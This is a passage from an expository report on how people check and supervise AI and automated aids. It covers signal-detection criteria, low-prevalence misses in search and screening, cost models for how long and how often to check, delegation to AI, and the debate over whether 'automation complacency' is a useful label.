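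The ideal criterion also depends on the checker's own ability, because the formula for c divides by d′. With an aid that is right 93% of the time, someone with a d′ of 2 should move 1.3 from the midpoint, and someone with a d′ of 1 should move 2.6. People who find the task hard therefore have the most reason to rely on the aid. *Leaving money on the table* (2026) tested both predictions with 127 people, in groups that differed in aid reliability and task difficulty. Every group moved less than the ideal amount, and the shortfall was largest with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task. The shortfalls substantially reduced accuracy.

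Users probably do defer more to an AI as it gets better, which is a common worry. But in these experiments, the amount of deference that the evidence justified grew faster than the amount users showed.

It is less certain that people are moving a cut-off. A model in which they sometimes adopt the aid's answer, however sure they are of their own, fitted Bartlett and McCarley's first set of experiments equally well. In the best-fitting version of that model, some people almost always deferred to the aid, others almost never did, and the rest were spread evenly in between. Bartlett and McCarley thought it implausible that people would differ so much, so they preferred the explanation that people move their cut-off, but by less than they should.

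Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tested the two accounts against each other in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*. Their participants judged from noisy numerical readings whether a signal was present, and the readings were noisier for some groups than for others. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people shift their cut-off on some trials and adopt the aid's answer on others. If that is right, an average shift of about half the ideal distance can hide two opposite faults, because the same person may accept the aid's answer without scrutiny on some items and give it too little weight on others.

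### Searching for rare targets

Research on visual search seems to point the other way. In these tasks, people look for a target among many other things, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase, and the usual complaint is that they report too few targets. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes the best-known demonstration, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

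The effect appears in clinics as well as laboratories. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancers stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer. Readers missed about 30% of the cancers in everyday practice, a much higher share than in the single session.

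A good AI leaves few defects among the items it doesn't flag. Only 0.58% of the unflagged circuit boards have a defect. That is close to the rate of cancer in screening mammograms, which Mitroff and Biggs put at about 0.5% in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. They analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage. Players were very poor at finding the rarest items, and detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency.

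Much of the low-prevalence effect is a change in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between searches in which 40–60% of displays had a target and searches in which 1–30% did. People were much stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations of the differences between people, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data.

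A large shift in the criterion isn't necessarily excessive. In Wolfe's experiment, hits fell from 93% to 70% as targets went from one in two to one in a hundred. If sensitivity stayed the same, the criterion rose by about 0.95. The ideal rise is ln 99 / d′, which is 1.5 for someone with a d′ of 3. A rise of 0.95 would have been enough only for someone with a d′ of about 4.8, who would hardly ever make a mistake. So people who missed 30% of the rare targets may still have adjusted too little, at least if a miss was equally serious, relative to a false alarm, in both conditions. Concern about missed rare targets comes from comparing people with their own performance when targets are common, while the complaint that criteria move too little comes from comparing them with an ideal, so the same shift can seem too large or too small.

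Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift in experiments where people were told after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that no target was present, and people may learn to expect none. Without feedback, the shift reverses in some tasks where people classify items one at a time, and they begin to count doubtful items as targets.

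Most checkers get little feedback of this kind. A defective board that leaves the factory may fail a year later in another country, and the person who passed it will never hear about it. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate how strict these checkers become.

### Stopping the search early

A searcher can miss a target without judging it. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* that the rarity of targets changes both the familiar cut-off applied to each item and a *quitting threshold*, which governs how long people search before deciding there is nothing to find. In their experiment, people gave up sooner on displays without a target when targets were rare, but they took the same time to find targets that were present, and d′ did not change.

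Eye-movement data support the idea. Kunar describes work by Rich and colleagues in which people searching for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target. Moving the cut-off would not help people find a crack in a corner they never inspected.

People set the quitting threshold partly by experience. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) studied this in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*. They used an eye tracker to add a target near where the person was looking, which let them control how long each target took to find without changing anything else about the display. The average detection time affected how long people kept searching when there was no target, but the variability of detection times did not. Becker and colleagues point out that searchers outside the laboratory often know only about the targets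 they find. Someone who finds one defect in several hundred boards has very little experience from which to set a threshold, and never learns if another minute of searching would have found a second defect.

Stopping a search early, as Paul does when he passes some boards unopened, can look like a stricter criterion in the usual measures. So the finding that rarity mainly affects c doesn't prove that people looked just as carefully and only judged more strictly. Wolfe and Van Wert needed response times to distinguish early stopping from a stricter criterion.

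### Mammograms with a computer's marks

Kunar's own experiments combine rare targets with images already screened by a computer. In the first, 20 people without medical training each searched 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions, and 100 of the 1,000 contained a cancer. A computer had put a red box on some of the images. It marked 60 of the cancers correctly, misplaced the box on 20 images with cancer, and left another 20 unmarked. It also marked 225 of the 900 healthy images.

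People missed the most cancers, and had the strictest criterion, when there was no box. They missed fewer when the box was in the wrong place, and fewest when it was in the right place. Kunar reads the misses on the unmarked and wrongly marked images as over-reliance. That reading is in line with earlier experiments, in which people who were given computer marks missed more of these cancers than people who weren't.

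Some of that reliance was justified. Only 20 of the 695 unmarked images (2.9%) had a cancer, compared with 10% of all the images, so people should have required more evidence before reporting one. Of the 305 marked images, 20 (6.6%) had a cancer outside the box. People therefore had more reason to search the rest of a marked image than an unmarked one, and they did miss fewer cancers there. But this comparison overstates how well they searched, because they answered only "present" or "absent", so anyone who mistook the healthy tissue in the box for a tumour got credit for finding the real one elsewhere.

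This experiment cannot show whether people shifted their criterion further than the odds justified, because it had no condition without the computer and set no penalty for a miss.

The timing of the computer's marks made some difference. When people could choose whether to see the marks after their own search, they asked for them on only 34% of trials. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically (32% vs. 26%) but raised far fewer false alarms (17% vs. 30%). In a second experiment, people who searched first and then always saw the marks missed fewer cancers than with automatic marks and raised no more false alarms.

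Searching before seeing the computer's marks doesn't guarantee a thorough search. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, cited by Kunar, readers who knew the marks would follow covered less of the image on their first look than readers who had no computer. They may have relied on the marks to catch what they missed.

### When looking takes effort

Dot images and mammograms differ in how much effort it takes to get the evidence. A dot image is a small patch in the middle of the screen that stays there until the person answers, and a glance gives them most of the information in it. Because looking takes almost no effort and is hard to avoid, people can go wrong mainly in how they weigh the evidence against the aid's verdict. In the dot task, they gave too much weight to what they saw.

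People checking a mammogram, a suitcase or a crowded circuit board have to move their eyes around it to gather evidence, which takes time and effort. They decide how much evidence to collect as well as how much to require before reporting a target. When a machine has already found most of the targets, there is less to gain from searching further, so people search less. The formula for β doesn't include the decision about how much to search, because it starts from an impression that the checker has already formed.

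An experiment by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, suggests that people may not check more often when an alarm misses more, if nobody points out the misses. Sixty students steered a simulated drill and could switch to a second window to see whether a cart was ready. An alarm told them when to switch, but it missed some carts. The four versions of the alarm were equally sensitive, but some sounded more readily than others and so missed fewer carts. Students with the alarm that missed the most made no more unprompted checks than the rest. However, switching windows took little effort, so students with any version may have had little reason to limit their checks.

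If reduced effort adds a second source of error to a sluggish cut-off, people should fall further below the ideal in a search task than in a task with dots. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) found that people searching luggage images with an automated aid fell far short of ideal performance, and considerably further short than people in earlier experiments with abstract images. Effort may not explain the whole difference, because searching can also be harder, and harder tasks widen the gap by themselves.

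The two tendencies can also cancel out in the hit rate. In the factory where a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, a checker who moves their cut-off only half the ideal distance would find 87% of the remaining defects if they searched every unflagged board. If they passed a quarter of those boards without searching them, they would find 65%, the same as a checker with the ideal cut-off who searches them all. But they would pull about 122 sound boards off the line, instead of 45.

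## How much checking is worth, and to whom

Checking each item for longer catches more errors but costs more money, so at some point another minute isn't worthwhile. That point depends on how often the AI errs, how quickly the checker finds errors, what an uncaught error costs and what a minute of checking costs.

### The best number of minutes

Suppose an AI assesses insurance claims, and a checker reviews each assessment before the insurer pays. A share q of the assessments contain an error. An uncaught error costs L, and a minute of checking costs k. The model also needs a *detection function*, the probability of catching an error as a function of the effort spent checking. A common choice is

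probability of catching an error in s minutes = 1 − e^(−αs)

This curve describes someone who searches at random and sometimes looks in the same place twice. A higher α means they find errors faster. With α = 0.2, the checker catches about 18% of the remaining errors each minute, which adds up to half of all errors in 3.5 minutes and 86% in ten.

The expected cost per claim is the cost of the checker's time plus the expected loss from errors that get through:

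cost = ks + qLe^(−αs)

After s minutes, further checking reduces the expected loss at a rate of αqLe^(−αs) per minute. The checker should continue while this is more than k and stop when the two are equal. Solving for s gives the best checking time:

s* = (1/α) ln(αqL/k)

If αqL is at most k, checking costs more than it saves from the start, and s* is zero.

With L = $200, k = $1 and α = 0.2, the results are as follows.

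| AI error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Claims still wrong afterwards | Total cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 minutes | 75% | 2.5% | $11.93 |
| 5% | 3.5 minutes | 50% | 2.5% | $8.47 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0% | 2.5% | $5.00 |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 1% | $2.00 |

When the AI errs on 10% of claims, the first minute of checking costs $1 and prevents about $3.63 in expected losses. The seventh minute prevents $1.09 and the eighth only $0.89, so the checker should stop just before the seven-minute mark.

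The *break-even error rate* is the AI error rate below which a check costs more than it is expected to save. In this model it is k/(αL), or 2.5% here. If any checking is worthwhile, the share of claims still wrong after the best amount of checking is also k/(αL), because the checker stops when too few errors are left to justify another minute. That number doesn't depend on how many errors there were at the start.

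So if the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2.5%, the insurer saves seven minutes per claim, but its customers get as many wrong decisions as before. They benefit only if the error rate falls below 2.5%. The checker's hit rate falls from 75% to zero, which would alarm most managers, even though the checker has spent the right amount of time at each error rate.

Checking too little can also cost little. With an AI error rate of 5%, skipping the check entirely doubles the number of wrong claims but raises the total cost per claim by only $1.53.

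### When a better AI leaves more errors

The constant final error rate depends on the detection curve. Suppose the checker instead catches a share 1 − 1/(1 + αs) of errors, so that the last errors are harder to find. The break-even error rate is still 2.5%. If the AI's error rate is 10%, the best checking time is now five minutes, which leaves 5% of claims wrong. If the AI's error rate is 5%, the best checking time is about two minutes, which leaves 3.5% wrong. On this curve, customers get part of the benefit of a better AI straight away.

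The final error rate can also rise when the AI improves. Suppose the original curve applies, but the checker must read the file for two minutes before finding any errors. If the AI errs on 6% of claims, it's worth reading the file and then searching for 4.4 minutes. This costs $11.38 per claim in total, compared with $12 for not checking, and leaves 2.5% of claims wrong. If the AI's error rate then falls to 5%, checking would cost $10.47 per claim and not checking $10, so the checker should stop checking. This saves the insurer money but doubles the share of claims left wrong, from 2.5% to 5%.

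These calculations ignore false alarms and the cost of correcting errors. They also apply one error rate to every claim, but a checker who knows which claims the AI is more likely to get wrong should spend more time on those.

### Whose loss counts

The insurer bears the $200 loss. An error that gets through may harm the checker much less, perhaps through a reprimand they would pay $50 to avoid. If a minute of checking still costs them the equivalent of $1 in tiredness or lost time for other work, their break-even error rate is 10%.

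| AI error rate | Best time for the insurer | Best time for the checker | Claims still wrong if the checker decides | Extra cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 10% | $8.07 |
| 10% | 6.9 minutes | 0 | 10% | $8.07 |
| 5% | 3.5 minutes | 0 | 5% | $1.53 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 2.5% | $0 |

The last column compares the checker's choice with the insurer's, counting the checker's time at $1 a minute and each uncaught error at $200. When the AI's error rate is between 2.5% and 10%, not checking at all is rational for the checker but bad for the insurer. This conflict becomes less costly as the AI improves, and it disappears when the error rate reaches 2.5%. If an uncaught error cost the insurer $20,000, the conflict would continue until the error rate fell to 0.025%.

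Loafing therefore doesn't require irrationality. Suppose the checker used to assess claims alone, with errors in 10% of their first drafts. Everyone knew whose mistakes they were, and an uncaught error was as bad for the checker as for the insurer. The checker would have spent 6.9 minutes reviewing each draft. Now an AI writes the drafts and errs on 5% of them. If the checker still cared as much about an uncaught error, they would spend 3.5 minutes, and the reduction would be rational reliance. But some of the blame now goes to the AI, its vendor and the manager who bought it. If the checker's own loss from an uncaught error falls to $50, they do no checking. They should still have spent 3.5 minutes, so the further drop to zero is loafing, even though the checker knows the odds and has acted in their own interest.

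Seeing only that the checker had stopped would not be enough to infer this motive. The best checking time depends on the ratio of k to L, so a checker who cares about the full $200 but finds each minute four times as costly would also stop at 10%. They might be exhausted or have a backlog of more urgent claims.

The insurer can change the checker's incentives. A bonus of $150 for each error found would make an error worth $200 to the checker, and a payment of 75 cents per minute of checking would have the same effect on their choice. With an AI error rate of 10%, the bonus would cost the insurer $11.25 per claim and the payment for time $5.20. Either would prevent $15 in losses from uncaught errors. Paying for time is cheaper, but it works only if the insurer can tell whether a checker is reading a file or has just left it open.

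An insurer can also neglect losses that other people bear. If a wrong decision costs the insurer $200 and the customer another $600, the break-even error rate for the two together is about 0.6%. At an AI error rate of 2%, the insurer would have no financial reason to check, though its customers would have good reason to want it to. In the Robodebt scheme, much of the harm likewise fell on people who received wrong debt notices.

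### Doing the job by hand

So far, the checker has had to use the AI and could decide only how long to check. Many workers can also do the task without it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much of the work to give to the AI and how much effort to spend checking its output. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand. Workers differ in how well they catch the AI's errors and in how much effort the task takes them.

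When the worker gives the whole task to the AI, the chance of a correct result is

AI's success rate + (AI's error rate × chance of catching the error × worker's own success rate)

The worker weighs this chance against the effort of checking. The institution also values correct results, usually more than the worker does, and only part of the worker's effort counts against its payoff. Huang and colleagues define *worker quality* as the institution's payoff when the worker acts in their own best interest.

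The worker does everything by hand (manual work), gives everything to the AI and checks its output (verified delegation), or gives everything to the AI without checking (pure delegation). Mixing manual and delegated work is never better in the basic model. Each task handed over brings the same expected gain or loss, so if handing over one is worthwhile, handing over all of them is too.

This makes sudden changes possible. In Huang and colleagues' numerical example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. A correct result instead of a wrong one is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also subtracts 30% of the worker's effort from its own payoff. Suppose a worker is quick at the task, so that doing it by hand takes only 1 point of effort, but is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. Delegating would save this worker 1 point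 of effort but lose them 1.4 points through expected mistakes, so they do the task by hand.

Now suppose the AI's success rate rises to 70%. The worker loses only 0.7 points to mistakes by delegating, so they switch completely to unchecked AI output. Their success rate falls from 75% to 70%, leaving the institution one point worse off after buying a better AI.

Getting slightly better at checking can also make someone switch from manual work to delegation before they check well enough for the institution to benefit. The damage can be small, though. With these numbers, the switch lowers the success rate by about one percentage point for a worker who gives up 1 point to do the task.

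Checking itself changes more gradually. In the basic model, a worker who delegates and slowly gets better at catching errors starts with a little checking and does more as it becomes worthwhile. The amount of checking jumps from zero only with a different detection curve, on which the first bit of effort finds very little. The same jump occurred for the checker who had to read the file first. Huang and colleagues also examine an extension in which each additional task is harder to delegate than the last, which smooths the jumps between manual work and delegation.

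The workers who gain most from AI are good at catching errors. Someone who is slow at the task but checks well may fall short of an employer's standard without AI and meet it with AI. A fast worker who checks badly can meet the standard without AI and fall short with it. In the same example, a worker who needs 2 points of effort to do the task and checks poorly drops from 75% correct to 65% with AI. An equally fast worker who checks much better can reach about 80%.

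In this model, an institution can get worse results than before it had AI only if the AI is less accurate than the worker. If the AI is at least as accurate and saves effort, delegating helps the institution even when nobody checks. The institution may still get less checking than it wants, and so miss a further improvement. A loss also requires that the worker and the institution value results and effort differently. Otherwise, a worker who knew the AI's accuracy would ignore the AI whenever it did more harm than good, and access to it could never make the institution worse off.

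Some common conditions make harmful delegation more likely. Workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate too much, while those who underestimate it do more by hand, which limits both the losses and the gains from AI. A deadline can rule out manual work and push poor checkers into passing on AI output unread. Larger rewards for results have mixed effects on the institution because it has to pay for them. Rewarding visible checking narrows the range of workers who do worse with AI than without it, though some still do.

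Huang and colleagues also show how to fit their model, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. Alone, the clinician got 44.7% of cases right and the AI got 36.8%. The clinician with the AI got 39.5%. From these figures, they estimated that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better working alone.

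This is only an illustration. The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 correct cases, so the estimate of the clinician's ability to catch errors comes from a difference of one X-ray. The researchers also excluded cases in which the AI was right and the clinician overruled it, because the model doesn't allow for that mistake. The experiment required the clinician to see the AI's output, so the data can't show whether clinicians choose between delegating and working alone as the model predicts.

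### When a machine increases effort

A reliable machine can also make people work harder. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) study this in *Human and Machine* with a model of rational inattention, an economic theory in which people choose how much attention to give a decision because the more they reduce their uncertainty, the more effort it takes.

Imagine a doctor deciding whether patients have a disease. Attention takes so much effort that the doctor stops examining a patient once 80% sure either way. A doctor who starts out 90% sure that a patient is healthy sends the patient home without an examination. If half of all patients have the disease, the doctor examines everyone.

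A machine now assesses part of the evidence perfectly, with no effort from the doctor. If it finds a problem, the disease is still possible and the doctor has to weigh the rest of the evidence. If it finds none, the patient is certainly healthy. Assuming both kinds of misdiagnosis are equally bad, the formulas in the proofs by Boyacı and colleagues give these expected results for 1,000 patients.

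| Situation | Patients the doctor examines | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients diagnosed as sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 are sick, doctor alone | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 are sick, machine leaves 250 uncertain | 250 | 33 | 17 |
| 500 are sick, doctor alone | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 are sick, machine leaves 625 uncertain | 0 | 0 | 125 |

When the disease is rare, the machine turns an easy decision into a difficult one. Among the 250 patients it can't clear, 40% are sick, so the doctor is no longer sure enough to send them home. The doctor does more work and finds two-thirds of the sick patients instead of none. When the disease is common, the machine makes the decision easier. It clears 375 healthy patients, and 80% of the rest are sick, which is enough for the doctor to diagnose them all without an examination.

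In both situations, the total number of mistakes falls but false alarms rise. Boyacı and colleagues prove that machine input of this kind always improves overall accuracy and never increases misses. Whether false alarms increase depends on how common the disease is, how much effort attention takes and how strongly the machine's finding suggests disease. They also prove that a weaker machine, one that never settles a case completely, can increase misses too when most patients are sick.

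The machine is most likely to increase a doctor's effort when the doctor is short of time. A rushed doctor working alone may not examine low-risk patients at all, so any examination the machine prompts is extra work. A doctor who has time to become 95% sure would already be examining patients with a 10% risk of disease. For that doctor, the machine in the second row of the table would reduce total effort by about 6%, because the work saved on patients it clears is slightly more than the work added on uncertain ones.

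ESMT Berlin's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too* (2023), the business school's announcement of the research, warns that introducing AI to speed up decisions can backfire. It can if the aim is to save time, but in the rare-disease example, the extra work halves the number of misdiagnoses, and the doctor considers it worth the effort. These results come from a mathematical model of a person who allocates attention perfectly, which real doctors may not do.

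As in the insurance example, the error rate is constant wherever an examination is worthwhile. The doctor working alone stops at 80% certainty whether the initial risk was 30% or 60%, so a fifth of the diagnoses are wrong in either case. This holds only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

However, the insurance checker was looking for the AI's mistakes, while the doctor's machine makes none and only leaves some cases undecided. The result is therefore better evidence of how people handle the cases a machine flags than of how carefully they check the ones it clears.

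### Mazes and money

All of these models assume that people respond to the time and effort checking takes and to its benefits. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five online studies with 731 people in total. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Participants practised with feedback, then did the test mazes without it.

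The main measure was how often people accepted a wrong suggestion, which Vasconcelos and colleagues call overreliance. In this report, over-reliance means following the AI more often than a rational person would. The two definitions differ because a rational person may accept some wrong suggestions when checking takes a lot of effort.

In the first study, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so people could spot the mistake by tracing it. The highlighting made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes. On hard mazes (50 by 50), it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions and answer more accurately.

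The effort model can explain this. A highlighted path raises α, the speed at which people find errors. On an easy maze, the path saves little work because people can find the exit quickly anyway, but on a hard one, tracing the path is much quicker than solving the maze.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI described its path in words ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation. Another group saw the path in blue from the point where it illegally crossed a wall, which made the mistake obvious. Nobody in this group accepted a wrong suggestion, though it had only 15 people.

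In another study, 114 participants worked on hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. The last study estimated how much money explanations were worth to people, who valued them more when the mazes were harder or the explanations easier to follow.

Some of the wrong answers people accepted were probably not worth catching, at least financially. If the AI gets one maze in five wrong, a perfect check is worth 0.2 cents per maze at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one. Participants in the other studies typically earned $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, the low bonus would justify about half a second of checking, and the high bonus about 30 seconds. The first three studies paid no bonus for correct answers, so people had no direct financial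 reason to check. Many checked anyway, perhaps because they enjoyed the puzzles or wanted to do the job properly.

The studies are good evidence against the idea that people accept an AI's mistakes out of a bias that incentives can't change, but weaker evidence about how much people checked. Someone who searched a large maze carefully and got lost could accept the same wrong exit as someone who never looked, so part of the effect of difficulty may come from people being less able to spot mistakes rather than from checking less. The bonus may also have had a larger effect than it would in a workplace, because each participant experienced both rates and could compare them.

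The bonus doesn't separate loafing from rational reliance either, because a larger reward for correct answers should make both a loafer and a rational checker work harder.

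## How often to look, and how to notice that the AI has changed

The insurance checker looked at each claim once, and an error they missed did its damage only once. Other failures continue until somebody notices. An AI agent (a program that carries out a long job by itself) might misread a new version of a claim form and then misread every copy that arrives. Its supervisor has to choose how often to check it, and judge from those checks whether it is still as reliable as they thought, which gets harder the less they check.

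### The best gap between looks

Suppose failures begin at random at a rate of λ per hour, and each one costs L for every hour it continues. A look costs k and always reveals a failure, which the supervisor then fixes. Someone who looks every T hours spends k/T per hour on looking. On average a failure begins halfway between two looks, so it runs for T/2 hours. The total cost per hour is

cost = k/T + λLT/2

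A longer gap lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the best gap:

T* = √(2k/(λL))

This assumes failures are rare enough that two seldom begin in the same gap. With k = $1 and L = $200, the results are as follows.

| Failure rate | Best gap | Average time until a failure is found | Loss per failure | Time in failure per 1,000 hours | Total cost per hour |
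|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | $100 | 5 hours | $2.00 |
| One per 1,000 hours | 3.2 hours | 95 minutes | $316 | 1.6 hours | $0.63 |
| One per 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours | $1,000 | 0.5 hours | $0.20 |

When the system becomes ten times more reliable, the supervisor should look about a third as often, and each failure then lasts about three times as long. The system still spends much less time in failure overall. But an investigator who studied only one failure would find that it had lasted an hour and a half while the supervisor did something else, which would look bad.

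The insurance checker should stop checking once the error rate falls below the break-even point. Here the checks become less frequent but never stop, because an undetected failure keeps adding to the loss.

Waiting twice or half as long as the best gap between checks raises the total cost per hour by only 25%. For example, a supervisor of the least reliable system who looks every two hours instead of every hour will find failures twice as late, at an extra cost of 50 cents an hour.

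Agents may need closer supervision than the formula suggests, because they build on their own earlier work. If an agent misunderstands a request in the first hour, everything it produces afterwards may have to be discarded. If the loss grows with the square of the time a failure has been running, the best gap between checks grows with the cube root of reliability, so a tenfold improvement in reliability justifies a gap only 2.2 times as long. Some failures, such as a payment to the wrong account, do all their harm at once. Scheduled checks don't help with those, so the supervisor has to approve the payment before the agent makes it.

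### Watching dials

Research on how often people look at machines grew out of aviation. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, started from the fact that the eyes can't point at two instruments that are far apart at once, so anyone monitoring several must sample each one. They borrowed a sampling standard from communications engineering, where reconstructing a signal whose fastest component repeats W times per second requires at least 2W samples per second. A dial whose needle swings quickly therefore needs more frequent looks than one whose needle drifts.

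*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes Senders's test of this on people. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a needle crossed a threshold. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, close to what the theory predicts. In later experiments with six dials, the rate rose much less steeply with W, at 0.18 + 0.61W.

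The flatter line means that the same people looked too little at the fast dials and too much at the slow ones. The fastest dial, with a W of 0.48, needed 0.96 looks per second and got about 0.47. The slowest, with a W of 0.03, needed 0.06 and got about 0.20. One explanation is that people forgot where the slow needles had been.

However, people may be able to see how fast a needle is moving as well as where it is. In that case they need only W looks per second, half the original number. By this standard, people looked at the fastest dial almost exactly as often as they should. Whether the same behaviour counts as neglect therefore depends on which standard the researcher applies.

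Neither standard accounts for how serious it is to miss a signal, but a model by Carbonell, described by Eisma and colleagues, does. In the model, looking at one instrument delays looking at the others, and the longer an instrument goes unchecked, the greater the risk that it has crossed its limit. The best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk, weighted by how serious it would be to miss the crossing.

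Senders and colleagues had also suggested that people decide when to look again from what they saw last time, so a needle close to its limit deserves another glance soon. Equipment in the 1960s could not record the needles and the eyes together, so this remained a guess until Eisma and colleagues had 86 students watch six dials in seven 90-second videos. The students' overall viewing pattern was very similar to Senders' original results. But their chance of looking at a dial depended on its needle's position and speed, so they weren't following a fixed timetable. They also came closer to the theory's rates when the fast dials were in the middle of the display, where reaching them took less eye movement.

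The best gap between looks, T*, is therefore an average for someone who learns from each look only whether the system has failed. A supervisor who sees an agent hesitate over a form should look again sooner, and one who sees it finish a simple batch can wait longer, so irregular gaps in a log are not evidence of carelessness.

### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Even an operator who monitors perfectly can miss faults. Say an operator has 20 equally important displays, each display takes one second to read, and a fault shows for ten seconds before it disappears. An operator who never rests reads each display every 20 seconds and misses half of the faults. Watching only ten displays doesn't help, since the operator then catches every fault on those and none on the rest.

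Moray and Inagaki's central argument in 2000 was that before calling an operator complacent, a researcher has to say how often an ideal operator would have looked, and then show that the real one looked less often. Counting missed signals does neither. In Moray's 2003 terms, an operator who looks less often than the ideal is complacent, one who looks more often is sceptical, and one who looks as often as the ideal is "eutactic", from the Greek for well ordered.

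They were objecting to conclusions drawn from a well-known experiment, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Across two studies, 40 people operated a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose system varied. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

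The last result shows that the failures were easy enough to see. People missed them because their attention was on steering and fuel. Parasuraman and colleagues saw this as the first evidence of how complacency affects performance. Their view has some support, since the group with varying reliability did all three tasks and still caught more failures.

But the varying group had an extra reason to look. When a system may be in a good or a bad phase, looking helps the operator judge which it is and how closely to watch for the next few minutes. Looking at a system that never changes has no such benefit. An ideal operator might therefore look at the varying system more often, so the difference between the groups can't show that the constant group looked too little. To show that, we would need to know how serious a missed malfunction was compared with a lapse in steering.

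Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind and calculated the loss from any other way of dividing it. In their model, the best pattern of looking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. This can happen, despite the apparent conflict with the square-root formula, when faults show for a fixed time and catching one is worth the same early or late. If faults show for ten seconds, looking more often than every ten seconds catches no more of them, and looking less often misses some. The best gap is therefore ten seconds at any failure rate high enough to justify looking at all.

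When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to existing data, the people with constant, highly reliable automation had the least efficient pattern of looking, so they were monitoring worse than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. If reliability had gradually made them neglectful, we would expect it to become less efficient. They may instead have needed time to learn how to divide their attention.

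Another way to set a standard is to count the checks a task requires. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in 2008 with a simulated life-support system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. They counted the readings a person would have to look up to be sure a diagnosis was right, and compared that with the number people did look up. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than people who had only been warned that it might. This method measures complacency, but its standard is complete verification, which can be stricter than the stakes justify.

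Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and rejected complacency itself as an explanation. They argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. They wanted researchers to spend less time inferring states of mind and more time describing what people do.

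Accident statistics give some support to the complaint about labels. According to Aerossurance, when British rail investigators reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005, the most common classification was "complacency and over familiarity", at 75%. Complacency may be a very common cause, or investigators may use the label when nothing more specific comes to mind. Aerossurance also mentions a widely used scheme for classifying human error that lists complacency without defining it.

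Other researchers published a reply defending the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload, and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you). They argued that researchers can define and measure each one, and that many experiments support it. The reply is fair about these three concepts, but complacency wasn't one of them. Dekker returned to the dispute in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), where he objected to a model from the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that links complacency to biased attention and lost awareness. He cited John Flach's earlier warning that such explanations are circular, because the missed signal is also the evidence for the lost awareness that supposedly caused it.

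A stated standard avoids this and makes the argument more useful. The operator's employer now has to explain why the standard is once an hour rather than once every three hours, which depends on failure rates and costs.

### What a clean record proves

So far we have assumed that the supervisor knows the failure rate. In practice they have to estimate it, usually from a run of correct outputs.

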